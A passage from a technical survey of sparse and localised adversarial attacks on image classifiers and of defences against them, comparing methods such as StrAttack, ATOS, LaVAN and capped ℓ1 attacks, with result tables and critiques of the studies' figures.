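| ImageNet, StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

On CIFAR-10, StrAttack changed a sixth as many coordinates as the Carlini and Wagner attack, with almost the same ℓ2 size. On ImageNet, it changed a fifth as many, but the ℓ2 size rose by more than half and the largest change more than doubled. These reductions in coordinates come from sparsity as well as grouping, since the Carlini and Wagner attack used for comparison doesn't limit how many coordinates it changes. The results are therefore consistent with the ATOS experiments, where both versions were sparse and the grouped attacks changed more pixels.

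Xu and colleagues also deleted the smallest changes from the Carlini and Wagner perturbations until they altered as few coordinates as StrAttack's. Only 6.7% of the trimmed perturbations still worked. The small changes were collectively important, so an attack has to choose its coordinates while it optimises the perturbation rather than trim a dense one afterwards.

StrAttack can finish with a refinement step much like GSE's second phase. This step deletes changes below a threshold, then minimises the loss and the ℓ2 size again over only the remaining coordinates, without the window penalty. The penalty shrinks every change in the windows it keeps, so removing the penalty lets the chosen coordinates take better values.

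### Superpixels

The borders of objects rarely follow a square grid. A superpixel is a connected patch of pixels with similar colours, so its border tends to follow edges in the image. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) describes an attack that can limit how many superpixels it changes. In targeted attacks, its grouped version changed an average of 6.88% of the groups on CIFAR-10 and 2.05% on ImageNet. It changed more coordinates than the scattered version because the grouped penalty does not limit the number of changes inside each superpixel.

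Shares of groups are hard to compare between attacks because they depend on how each attack divides the image, so Sadiku and colleagues count patches at every position. In their tests on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the homotopy attack changed an average of 55 pixels in 2.8 clusters, compared with 43 pixels in 1.9 clusters for GSE. The homotopy attack's perturbations had a smaller ℓ2 norm (0.64 compared with 0.76), but it took 499 seconds per image, compared with 2.9 seconds for GSE.

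Superpixels also suit black-box attacks, because there are far fewer of them than pixels. *SPARC*, an attack by Ho, Nguyen and Le presented at a conference in April 2026, ranks superpixels without a gradient. It hides random sets of superpixels, runs the network on each masked image, and scores each superpixel by the average confidence in the original class when that superpixel is visible. It then divides a total ℓ1 budget of 20 among the superpixels in proportion to their scores. A superpixel with a tenth of the total score and 500 pixels would receive a budget of 2, or a change of 0.004 per pixel. The attack works down the ranking in batches of about 5% of the superpixels until the network makes an error. If this fails, it makes stronger changes to the highest-ranked superpixels.

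Like an attribution score, this ranking measures how much a superpixel's current content supports the class, not how a small change to the superpixel would affect the model's output.

SPARC also applies the same change to every pixel in a superpixel. Ho and colleagues justify this by the correlation between neighbouring pixels, but they do not measure it. Pixels with similar colours can have derivatives of opposite signs, in which case the effects of a uniform change partly cancel.

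The results suggest that SPARC can succeed despite the cancellation. On 1,000 ImageNet images, it fooled an Inception-V3 network 99.6% of the time with an average of 72 runs, including those for the ranking. The best earlier superpixel attack in the comparison succeeded on 87.5%. In targeted attacks, SPARC succeeded on 65.7% of images, while the strongest attack without superpixels reached 99.2% with much larger perturbations. SPARC bases the directions of change in targeted attacks on the differences between the original image and images of the target class, so these perturbations don't rely on a single colour shift per region in the same way.

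The average ℓ2 size was 2.62 for untargeted attacks and 0.48 for targeted ones. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the untargeted perturbations were probably much larger than necessary on many images. SPARC evidently uses runs efficiently, but its untargeted results are weak evidence of the smallest regional change that would cause an error.

### Counting overlapping windows

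ATOS combines fixed windows with a region that can take almost any shape. It gives each window a smooth count:

$$\sum_G \left(1-\exp\left(-\frac{\|\delta_G\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right).$$

When $\sigma$ is small, a window contributes almost 1 if it contains a noticeable change and 0 if it contains none. On CIFAR-10, the windows are 4 × 4 pixels and start at every possible position, so each pixel away from the border belongs to 16 of them.

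Because the windows overlap, changing a pixel next to one already changed adds less to the penalty than changing a distant one. The first changed pixel activates 16 windows. Changing the pixel beside it activates only four more, while changing a distant pixel activates another 16. A 3 × 3 block activates 36 windows, and nine scattered pixels activate 144. The penalty therefore favours compact shapes without tying them to a grid. GSE has a similar effect because it lowers the penalty near changed pixels, but its penalties depend on the order in which pixels were added, whereas the ATOS penalty depends only on the current perturbation.

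Starting with a small $\sigma$ would make the problem hard to optimise, because the count would be nearly flat except close to zero. Heshmati and colleagues therefore start with a large $\sigma$, which makes the penalty convex and similar to a squared ℓ2 norm. They then reduce $\sigma$ in stages, usually halving it each time, and run 200 iterations per stage. Finally, the attack rounds every value to one of the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, which removes the smallest changes. If the rounded image no longer causes the intended error, the attack gives the loss more weight and starts again.

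Heshmati and colleagues compared ATOS with GSE, counting the 8 × 8 patches that contain a change. The hardest target is the class with the lowest confidence. ATOS succeeded on every image, and GSE succeeded on 98.4% to 99.6% of them.

| Model and goal | GSE: pixels | GSE: patches | ATOS: pixels | ATOS: patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 29 | 150 | 15 | 146 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest target | 75 | 267 | 52 | 259 |
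| ImageNet ResNet-152, untargeted | 558 | 1,392 | 666 | 998 |
| ImageNet ResNet-152, hardest target | 2,953 | 5,830 | 1,957 | 2,261 |

On CIFAR-10, the two attacks touch almost the same number of patches. A solid 4 × 4 block away from the border touches 121 patches, so 15 pixels in 146 patches are close to a single block. On ResNet-152, ATOS is clearly more compact, although it needs about a fifth more pixels in the untargeted case.

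The results for the vision transformer are less reliable. The pixel and patch counts are both 860 in the untargeted ATOS entry, and they are also identical in the entry for the hardest target. Since a compact region normally touches more overlapping patches than it has pixels, at least one count in each pair is probably wrong.

### Time series and 3D scans

In a time series, the neighbours of a time step are the steps just before and after it. If the eight pixels in the earlier example were time steps with the same gradient magnitudes, step 2 would have the largest magnitude, but the three-step interval with the largest sum, 13, would be steps 5 to 7. The trend-adaptive interval attack picks its intervals by gradients over windows, which can avoid the mistake of growing an interval around the strongest single step.

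This approach is practical because a series has few intervals of a given length. A series of 1,000 steps has 951 intervals of 50 steps, and a running sum can score them all in one pass. An image has far too many connected 50-pixel shapes to score them all, so image attacks have to restrict the shapes in advance or grow them step by step.

The attacker's budget has to set the length of the interval, because the sum of magnitudes never falls as the interval gets longer. This sum is the right score only if the attack can move each step in its own best direction. If the attack shifts the whole interval up or down, derivatives of opposite sign cancel, as they do in a superpixel.

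A 3D scan is a list of points without a grid. Points next to each other in the list may be on opposite sides of the object, so an attack has to define neighbours by distance. The one-point attack on 3D point clouds changes a single point, which is as localised as an attack can be. An attack that changes more points can include all those within a fixed radius of the seed or a fixed number of those nearest to it.

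The two definitions differ when the density of the scan varies. If the points on a flat surface form a square grid, a point has 80 neighbours within 5 cm when the spacing is 1 cm, but only four when the spacing is 5 cm. A fixed radius therefore gives regions of similar size with very different numbers of points, while a fixed number of neighbours gives regions of very different sizes. An attack limited to k points needs the fixed number, and one that imitates a physical object stuck to a surface needs the fixed radius.

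Moving a point in a 3D scan also changes its distances to all the others, so it can end up with different neighbours, whereas changing a pixel's colour leaves its neighbours the same. Some classifiers for 3D scans group nearby points as part of their calculation, and their gradient treats these groups as fixed. The gradient therefore doesn't account for what happens when a point moves far enough to change groups, just as the gradient of a ReLU network doesn't account for when a unit will switch.

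## Measured trade-offs between concentration and size

Under the linear approximation, an attack with a fixed total change is predicted to get weaker as that change is spread over more coordinates. In the earlier example with gradient magnitudes of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, suppose the ℓ1 budget is 0.3. Without a cap on the change per coordinate, the attack puts the whole change on the first coordinate and the margin falls by 2.4. With a cap of 0.15 it needs two coordinates and the margin falls by 1.8, and with a cap of 0.1 it needs three and the margin falls by 1.4.

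With a budget $B$ and a cap $c$ per coordinate, the attack can change about $B/c$ coordinates by the full amount, and the predicted drop is $B$ times their average gradient magnitude. A cap therefore reduces the predicted drop most when the magnitudes fall off quickly.

### Capping every coordinate

Shirian and colleagues measured this trade-off by fixing the ℓ1 budget and lowering the cap in steps from 1, which has no effect, through 64/255 and 32/255 to 2/255. They ran ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, on six ordinary classifiers, giving 18 settings. The budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has equally small images in 100 classes, and 20 on ImageNet. For each setting, they reported the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate.

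A cap of 32/255 or tighter was enough in all 18 settings. At the selected caps, the median setting kept 97% of its success rate, while the largest change fell by 80% and the effective support rose by 177%. The table shows the results for ℓ1-APGD.

| Model | Selected cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in largest change | Rise in effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% | 146% |
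| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8/255 | 96.9% | 93.0% | 88% | 269% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 97.5% | 93.9% | 89% | 325% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 97% | 1,032% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% | 743% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 96% | 649% |

SLIDE needed caps of 8/255 to 32/255, and its effective support rose by only 31–96%. SLIDE already spreads each step evenly over 1% of the coordinates, so a cap has less effect.

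Some of the rise in effective support follows arithmetically from the cap on each change. If no coordinate changes by more than $c$, a perturbation with an ℓ1 size of $L$ has an effective support of at least $L/c$. With an ℓ1 size of 20 and a cap of 4/255, that is at least 1,275 coordinates. The experiment was needed to find out whether such a broad perturbation still causes errors.

A cap can weaken an attack without lowering its success rate, because an attack with more budget than it needs can lose part of its effect on the margin and still cause an error. When Shirian and colleagues halved the budget, ten of the 18 settings needed a looser cap and the other eight kept the same one, though 32/255 was still enough in all of them. Requiring 99% of the uncapped success rate instead of 95% raised the median cap from 8/255 to 32/255. Both results fit a linear approximation, in which spreading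 the change reduces its effect on the margin unless the derivatives are equal.

In the last row of the table, the cap raised the success rate, although a perfect attack could never do better with a cap, because every capped perturbation is also allowed without one. On ViT-B/16, ℓ1-APGD reached 78.8% with a cap of 32/255 and 63.5% without a cap, so the uncapped run missed many successful perturbations. The success rate at the selected cap of 4/255 was only 85% of that 78.8%. A longer search narrows such gaps. On 700 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, the advantage of a 64/255 cap fell from 4 points after one run to 2 points after five. A cap may help because it keeps each coordinate closer to its original value, where the derivative better predicts the effect of changing it.

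### The same total in two shapes

A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues measured the ℓ1 size of every successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image at exactly that size. The table gives the medians for ℓ1-APGD.

| Model | Largest change, capped | Largest change, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped |
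|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.063 | 0.306 | 90 | 37 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.016 | 0.457 | 1,770 | 215 |

The uncapped attack succeeded on 99.3% of these CIFAR-10 images and 97.0% of the ImageNet ones. For nearly all of them, a concentrated and a spread-out perturbation of the same total both cause an error. But the comparison includes only images on which the capped attack succeeded, so it leaves out any image that could be fooled only by large changes. It also doesn't measure how much extra total change the spreading requires, which would require comparing the smallest successful totals with and without the cap.

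The capped perturbations are still fairly sparse. On CIFAR-10, 5% of the coordinates, or 154 of 3,072, carried almost 99% of the total change.

In another test by Shirian and colleagues, attacks succeeded far less often when the cap was applied only after they had finished. Clipping every change to 16/255 after an uncapped run gave ℓ1-APGD a success rate of 46.7% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, compared with 92.2% when it optimised under the cap. For FMN, the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%. Clipping removes part of the change without moving it to other coordinates. FMN probably loses the most because it stops as close to the class boundary as it can, so removing almost any of the change restores the correct answer.

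### Adversarially trained models

The results were less uniform on four adversarially trained models. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ1 perturbations, ℓ1-APGD kept 97% of its success rate under a cap of 32/255. On a model trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together, both ℓ1-APGD and SLIDE needed a cap of 64/255. On two XCiT transformers trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, ℓ1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success rate even at 64/255, the loosest cap in the test.

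Training against ℓ∞ perturbations helps a model withstand small changes across the whole input, which are the changes an attacker is limited to when the change at each point is tightly capped. In a linear approximation, this training shrinks the sum of the gradient magnitudes, but a few large derivatives may remain, and only a concentrated attack can fully exploit them.

On the ImageNet XCiT, SLIDE kept its full success rate at 4/255, which seems to contradict this. But it succeeded on only 44 of 731 images (6.0%), compared with 152 (20.8%) for uncapped ℓ1-APGD. SLIDE had apparently not found the perturbations that a cap would exclude. A weak attack can therefore make a model look insensitive to concentration. The low success rates also make the 95% rule fragile, since it allows SLIDE to lose only two images.

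### Steering a capped budget with a fixed map

Under a cap, an attack has to choose which coordinates to fill. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, guided this choice with a gradient map computed once, at the clean image. Their attack could change coordinates by an average of 4/255, with caps that varied randomly around 12/255 from pixel to pixel. This budget is enough to fill about a third of the image. On CIFAR-10 it totals 48, twelve times the budget in the cap experiments, so these perturbations are far from sparse.

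The attack builds and uses the map as follows:

1. Compute the derivatives of the correct class's score at the clean image, and average their magnitudes over each pixel's colours.
2. Cut the highest 0.5% of these values down to the level of the next highest, so that a few extreme pixels don't dominate.
3. Rescale the values to an average of 1 and keep them between 0.05 and 8. Call the result $M$.
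4. Add a term to the attack's loss that rewards each pixel's change in proportion to $M - 1$.

Each unit of change adds a reward of 2 at a pixel with $M = 3$ and a penalty of 0.5 at a pixel with $M = 0.5$. The map favours changes at some pixels over others, but it does not rule out changes at any pixel or alter any cap.

Shirian and Vadaei compared this attack with three others under the same budget and caps: two versions of APGD (an adaptive form of PGD) and PMA, which follows the difference between class probabilities. On ten adversarially robust models, the map raised the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best of the three. The largest gain was on an ImageNet model, from 37.2% to 54.9%.

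The three other attacks spread their budget almost evenly, with 10.6% to 11.3% of the total change in the most important 10% of pixels. With the map, that share rose to between 19% and 30%. The upper figure is close to the maximum, because changing a tenth of the pixels by the cap of 12/255 uses 30% of a budget that averages 4/255 per pixel.

Shirian and Vadaei replaced the map with altered versions to find out how much of the gain came from its content. The table shows success rates on one model per collection.

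| Map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Shuffled at random | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Reversed, favouring unimportant pixels | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Model's own, blurred | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| Model's own | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A shuffled map gives 31% to 43% of the full gain, although it contains no information about where the model is sensitive. The remaining 57% to 69% depends on the model's own map. Blurring that map loses little of the gain, especially on ImageNet, which suggests that neighbouring pixels have similar importance.

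The linear approximation doesn't predict the gain from a shuffled map, since pixels chosen at random have the same average derivative as the whole image. The gain probably comes from the penalty. A pixel with a low value on the map keeps its change only if its effect on the loss outweighs the penalty, so even a random map removes changes that contribute little. Consistent with this, the shuffled map raised the share of the change in the truly important 10% of pixels from about 10.6% to 13.6%. When the attack instead rewarded change at every pixel, by using $M$ in place of $M - 1$, it did worse than with no map.

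More concentration can lower the success rate. On CIFAR-10, the rate peaked at 20.6% with a moderate weight on the map and fell to 14.7% with the highest weight, although the share of the change in important pixels kept rising. At the highest weight, the attack presumably relies too much on a map of the clean image and too little on the current gradient.

ℓ1-APGD, adapted to the same caps, was much stronger than the map-guided attack. It succeeded on 32.6% of images on a CIFAR-10 model, 49.2% on a CIFAR-100 model and 69.0% on an ImageNet model, compared with 18.0%, 32.5% and 36.0%. It chooses coordinates by the current gradient at every step. A fixed map therefore seems useful mainly for improving attacks that would otherwise spread their budget too evenly.

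### Confining the change to a preset region

In the cap experiments, the attack chose which coordinates to change. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) fixed the location in advance and used the gradient only to set the pixel values there. They replaced a 42 × 42 pixel square, about 2% of a 299 × 299 ImageNet photograph, with visible noise. The square was near a corner, where it was least likely to cover the main object. Each step of the attack raised the score of a chosen target class and lowered the score of the current highest-scoring class.

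In the first experiment, the noise was fitted to a single image and position, and its values could go beyond the valid range. An Inception-V3 network misclassified the image in 98% of about 100 trials and chose the target class in 91%. Moving the noise by a single pixel brought back the original class.

To make the noise work across different images and positions, Karmon and colleagues trained one square of noise for each of 14 target classes, using a random image and position at every step. They then placed each square in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. The table shows how much less effective the noise was when restricted to valid colours.

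| Values inside the square | Classified as the target | Any error |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 89% | 100% |
| Valid range only | 74.1% | 78.9% |

This agrees with the linear picture, in which almost any set of points can cause an error if their values can move far enough. Corner pixels probably don't have the largest derivatives, so limiting their values makes the attack clearly less effective. The outcome also depended on the classes. With valid colours, the "baseball" square worked on most kinds of image, while the "volcano" square rarely worked on any. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small square imitates classes with a distinctive local texture better than classes defined by their overall shape.

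They also tried to undo the attack by taking gradient steps over the whole image until the original class returned. Many of the changes fell outside the attacked square, and in some images the steps barely changed the square at all. The gradient at an attacked image is therefore an unreliable way to find the pixels that caused the error.

Localised perturbations can also be small changes instead of visible noise. *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces $L_p$ Norms of Adversarial Examples* (Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues, 2020) restricted an attack based on the sign of the cross-entropy gradient to part of an ImageNet image. Depending on the region, the perturbations had significantly smaller ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms than perturbations of the whole image. On average, 76% of the regional examples transferred from one model to another.

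The smaller ℓ0 size is expected, and the ℓ2 size of a perturbation made of changes of equal size can also fall when an attack leaves out coordinates with small derivatives. But restricting an attack to part of the image can't reduce the smallest possible ℓ∞ size, whether or not the classifier is linear, so the whole-image attack must have used larger changes than it needed. The result compares the perturbations that two attacks found, and gives little information about the smallest ones that exist.

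### Shrinking the region

In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) used the same kind of mask and shrank it step by step towards the centre of the image. They attacked an Inception-V3 network on 50 ImageNet photographs, using the fast gradient sign method, PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The paper describes the mask sizes of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 as fractions of the pixels, but its results suggest that they are fractions of the image's side length. The fast gradient sign method changes every coordinate in the mask by the same amount, so the average change over the whole image should shrink in proportion to the mask's area. With the smallest mask, the average change fell by 93.7%. This is close to the 93.75% expected for a square with a quarter of the image's side length, which covers 6.25% of its area. The table therefore treats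 the sizes as fractions of the side length. Its fifth column divides the reported average change by the mask's area, so its values are approximate.

| Attack | Area of mask | Success rate | Total change, relative to full image | Average change inside the mask, relative to full image | Extra iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | – |
| PGD | 56% | 100% | 0.79 | 1.4 | 66% |
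| PGD | 25% | 84% | 0.57 | 2.3 | 392% |
| PGD | 6% | 36% | 0.30 | 4.7 | 2,258% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 82% | 1 | 1 | – |
| Carlini and Wagner | 56% | 88% | 0.84 | 1.5 | 6% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 25% | 82% | 0.58 | 2.3 | 33% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 6% | 72% | 0.40 | 6.3 | 589% |

As the region shrinks, the total change falls and the change at each remaining pixel grows, as expected from the linear approximation. If the derivatives were equally large everywhere, the smallest mask would require 16 times the change per pixel and the same total. The change per pixel actually grew only about five- or sixfold. This may be partly because the centre usually contains the object and has larger derivatives. Another reason is that PGD's first step on the full image already moves every coordinate by 0.01, which is often more than necessary and inflates the baseline.

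With only 50 images, the small differences in success rate mean little. The rise from 82% to 88% for Carlini and Wagner's attack amounts to three images. One PGD figure also conflicts with the stated settings. With steps of 0.01 and a cap of 0.02, the gap between the largest increase and the largest decrease could at most double after the first step, but Reddy and Gujral report a rise of 289% for the smallest mask. The attack may have let changes grow beyond the cap.

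The increase in iterations is probably the most useful result for anyone measuring robustness. With the smallest mask, PGD needed more than 20 times as many iterations as on the full image. A test that gives regional attacks the same number of iterations as whole-image attacks could therefore overstate a model's robustness.

### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

An attack can also control how concentrated its perturbation is through the choice of norm used to limit the perturbation's size. Under the linear approximation, perturbations with bounded ℓp norm should become steadily more concentrated as $p$ falls from 2 towards 1. A coordinate with half the gradient magnitude of another moves a tenth as far at $p = 1.3$ and a thousandth as far at $p = 1.1$.

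Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested values of $p$ from 1 to 2 on nine network designs and four image collections. For every norm, model and collection, they chose the attack size that reduced accuracy to a third of its clean value, so that all the perturbations did similar damage. One of their two measures of sparsity, the Hoyer measure, is a rescaled form of the effective support $S$:

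$$\frac{\sqrt N-\sqrt S}{\sqrt N-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of coordinates. It is 1 when a single coordinate changes and 0 when all change equally. They also measured smoothness, mainly by how little a perturbation changes when it is blurred.

Smoothness rose with $p$ until about $p = 1.4$, then levelled off. Sparsity peaked at around $p = 1.3$ rather than at $p = 1$. The best compromise was usually a $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5, close to 1.3 for convolutional networks and somewhat higher for most transformers.

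The peak at 1.3 conflicts with the linear prediction for a single step, but the attacks take many steps. For $p$ above 1, Duhme and colleagues used a Frank–Wolfe attack, which blends each new step with the earlier ones. Near $p = 1$ each step changes few coordinates, but successive steps may change different ones, so the final perturbation can cover many. The valid range of pixel values also spreads the perturbation, because a coordinate that is already black or white can't use any more of the budget.

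The result at exactly $p = 1$ is weak evidence, because Duhme and colleagues switched to ℓ1-APGD there. They also describe the effect of the switch inconsistently, saying in one place that ℓ1-APGD's perturbations are less sparse than those of the other attack at $p = 1.01$ and in another that they are more sparse. Measured by the number of changed pixels, ℓ1-APGD's perturbations were less sparse on most models.

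The recommended range also depends on how one weighs the two goals. Duhme and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 within each setting and chose the $p$ whose worst score was best. This rescaling gives equal influence to measures that hardly vary and measures that vary a lot. Someone who cares only about the number of changed pixels would have no reason to use this compromise.

On adversarially trained models, attacks with $p$ near 1 had to change almost the whole image. Duhme and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks. But they trained these models on perturbations with $p$ between 1 and 2, which include fairly sparse ones, so the conclusion may not hold for models trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations.

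### Numerical size and visibility

None of the four sizes measures how easily a person would notice a change, so researchers often use computed measures of similarity instead. PSNR compares the largest possible pixel value with the average squared change. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. LPIPS and DISTS pass both images through a neural network and compare its internal responses, and DISTS is designed to account for both texture and structure. Greater similarity gives higher values of PSNR and SSIM but lower values of LPIPS and DISTS.

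The table shows how LPIPS and DISTS changed when attacks became less or more concentrated. The first three rows are medians from Shirian and colleagues for an ImageNet ResNet-50. The last row compares the map-guided attack of Shirian and Vadaei with PMA, averaged over four robust ImageNet models.

| Change in the attack | LPIPS before | LPIPS after | DISTS before | DISTS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
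| ℓ1-APGD, cap of 4/255 added | 0.0155 | 0.0049 | 0.0194 | 0.0074 |
| SLIDE, cap of 8/255 added | 0.0098 | 0.0073 | 0.0126 | 0.0104 |
| FMN, cap of 8/255 added | 0.0041 | 0.0025 | 0.0065 | 0.0044 |
| PMA replaced by map-guided attack | 0.0416 | 0.0506 | 0.0821 | 0.1025 |

The two papers' results are consistent. Spreading the change made the images more similar to the originals by these measures, and concentrating it made them less similar. Using the map also lowered SSIM from 0.950 to 0.937. The reductions under a cap remained when Shirian and colleagues compared only images on which both the capped and uncapped attacks had succeeded.

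Concentration only partly explains the perceptual scores. FMN without a cap scored lower on both LPIPS and DISTS than ℓ1-APGD with one, and it succeeded more often. FMN searches for the smallest total change that succeeds, while ℓ1-APGD may use its whole budget, so avoiding unnecessary change can matter as much as spreading it out. Across all successful perturbations in this test, the largest single change had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with LPIPS and 0.42 with DISTS.

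There is weaker evidence that confining a perturbation to a region makes it less visible. Reddy and Gujral found that SSIM rose by up to 8.7% for the fast gradient sign method, whose changes stay the same size as the mask shrinks. For PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, where the remaining changes grew, SSIM changed by at most 0.12%. A measure that averages over the whole image can also fail to reflect a conspicuous patch. The squares used by Karmon and colleagues are easy to see, although they leave 98% of the pixels unchanged.

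The two cap and allocation studies, the mask study and the norm study all relied on computed measures and did not test human viewers. Shirian and colleagues say that lower LPIPS and DISTS values do not show that people would miss a perturbation. Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read the altered digits, but not whether they could see the changes.

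## Defending against changes to a few points or one region

Training a classifier to withstand small changes across the whole image gives little protection against large changes to a few pixels. Changing at most 20 pixels per image, Zhong and Liu's sparse-AutoAttack cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations from 92.4% to 5.9%. The accuracy of a model trained against ℓ1 perturbations fell less, from 80.7% to 16.9%. Defences aimed at few-point attacks train the network on such perturbations, filter the image before classifying it, or classify copies of the image with most pixels hidden and take a vote over the results.

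### Training on few-pixel perturbations

In sparse adversarial training (sAT), Zhong and Liu run 20 iterations of Sparse-PGD on each training image and train the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. Their second method, sTRADES, uses the loss from an existing method called TRADES, which combines the ordinary loss on the clean image with a penalty for differences between the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed images.

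On CIFAR-10, the attack may change up to 120 pixels in training but only 20 in testing. Training uses either the projected or the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, chosen at random for each batch of images. The attack restarts its search for pixels less often than usual, because 20 iterations leave little time to recover from a restart.

A model trained with sAT has a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a robust accuracy of 36.2% under sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels. With sTRADES, the figures are 89.8% and 61.7%. With PGD0 and the TRADES loss, clean accuracy is almost the same as with sTRADES, at 90.0%, but robust accuracy is only 4.5%.

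A model trained against one attack needs to be tested with another. For example, sAT has a robust accuracy of 75% against Sparse-PGD but 35% against random search. Training can lower the loss by making few-pixel changes harmless, or by altering the gradient so that Sparse-PGD selects harmless pixels and misses harmful ones. The model scores well against Sparse-PGD in both cases. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, adding GRS to the ensemble lowered robust accuracy further, to 31.9% for sAT and 56.3% for sTRADES.

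Zhong and Liu's tests with squares imply that even the combined figure for sTRADES is too high. Sparse-PGD can place whole squares by scoring positions for a square instead of single pixels. When the ensemble used two 3 × 3 squares, sTRADES classified 46.7% of images correctly. Two such squares cover at most 18 pixels, so an attacker allowed to change 20 pixels could have made all of these changes. The model's robust accuracy at 20 pixels is therefore at most 46.7%, and the search over scattered pixels missed many successful perturbations.

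The gap is wider on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, where sAT kept 61.2% accuracy against 200 scattered pixels but only 10.0% against two 10 × 10 squares. One likely reason is that the possible positions of squares are easier to search. There are about 400,000 ways to place two 3 × 3 squares on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels. The models had also never trained against squares.

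Training on squares helps considerably, as the CIFAR-10 results show.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack with two 3 × 3 squares | Under attack with one 5 × 5 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| sTRADES on scattered pixels | 89.8% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| sTRADES on two 3 × 3 squares | 87.9% | 72.3% | – |
| sTRADES on one 5 × 5 square | 89.5% | – | 55.9% |

### Training on perturbed backgrounds

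Robustness to changes in a large region may not carry over to the rest of the image either. Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, trained small networks on images with perturbed backgrounds to make them rely less on the background. PGD could change each background pixel by up to 0.3 but could not change the middle of the image. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss on CIFAR-10, where lower is better.

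| Training images | Clean images | Attack on the background | Attack on the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.214 | 2.96 | 54.0 |
| Background perturbed | 0.211 | 0.23 | 45.4 |
| Whole image perturbed | 0.405 | 0.52 | 2.34 |

Training on perturbed backgrounds almost cancelled the effect of background attacks without raising the loss on clean images. It gave little protection once the attack could also change the middle of the image. Training on whole-image perturbations helped against both attacks but nearly doubled the loss on clean images.

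Rothberg and colleagues report these comparisons as losses, and a few confident errors can dominate an average loss. The table therefore doesn't show how many images each model classified correctly. All the attacks were versions of the PGD attack used in training, so a different attack might do more damage.

### Why sparse training is unstable

Most of the time in sparse adversarial training goes into the attack, so running one iteration instead of 20 would save a lot of time. But one-step sAT left Zhong and colleagues' model with a robust accuracy of 0.0%, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Letting the attack change 120 pixels during training didn't prevent it, and clean accuracy fell to 32.5%.

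Their explanation is that the best pixels to attack can change abruptly during training. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the weights before and after a training step, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the strongest perturbations of an image at those weights. If $L$ is the loss on the perturbed image, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L(\theta_2)\| \le a\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + b\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + c,$$

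where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants of the network. The first term vanishes as the training step gets smaller. The second may not, because even a tiny change in the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the best one to attack.

The possible jump is largest for few-pixel perturbations. Two perturbations of 120 pixels each can differ by up to 1 in each of 720 coordinates, a Euclidean distance of up to 26.8. The same calculation gives at most 6.9 for an ℓ1 limit of 24, 3.5 for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and 1 for an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. These distances are only upper bounds, but measurements agree with them. As the weights changed, the training loss curved more sharply for few-pixel perturbations than under the other limits, even when the attack could change just one pixel.

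Using 20 iterations doesn't by itself prevent catastrophic overfitting. Zhong and Liu's version of sAT stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it, which keeps the training gradients from growing too large. Without this rule, catastrophic overfitting also occurred in 20-step sAT with a training budget of 40 pixels, and training diverged with a budget of 120.

### A faster and smoother method

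Zhong and colleagues developed Fast-LS-ℓ0, which smooths the training loss, to make one-step training work. It starts from one-step sTRADES and adds two existing techniques.

The first technique uses soft labels, which are based on a running average of the network's earlier predictions. For an image of a cat, the target might be 90% cat and 10% dog instead of 100% cat. Zhong and colleagues proved that soft labels lower their bound on how fast the loss can change with the weights. The second technique adds random noise to the training images, which may help by changing pixels that the one-step attack misses.

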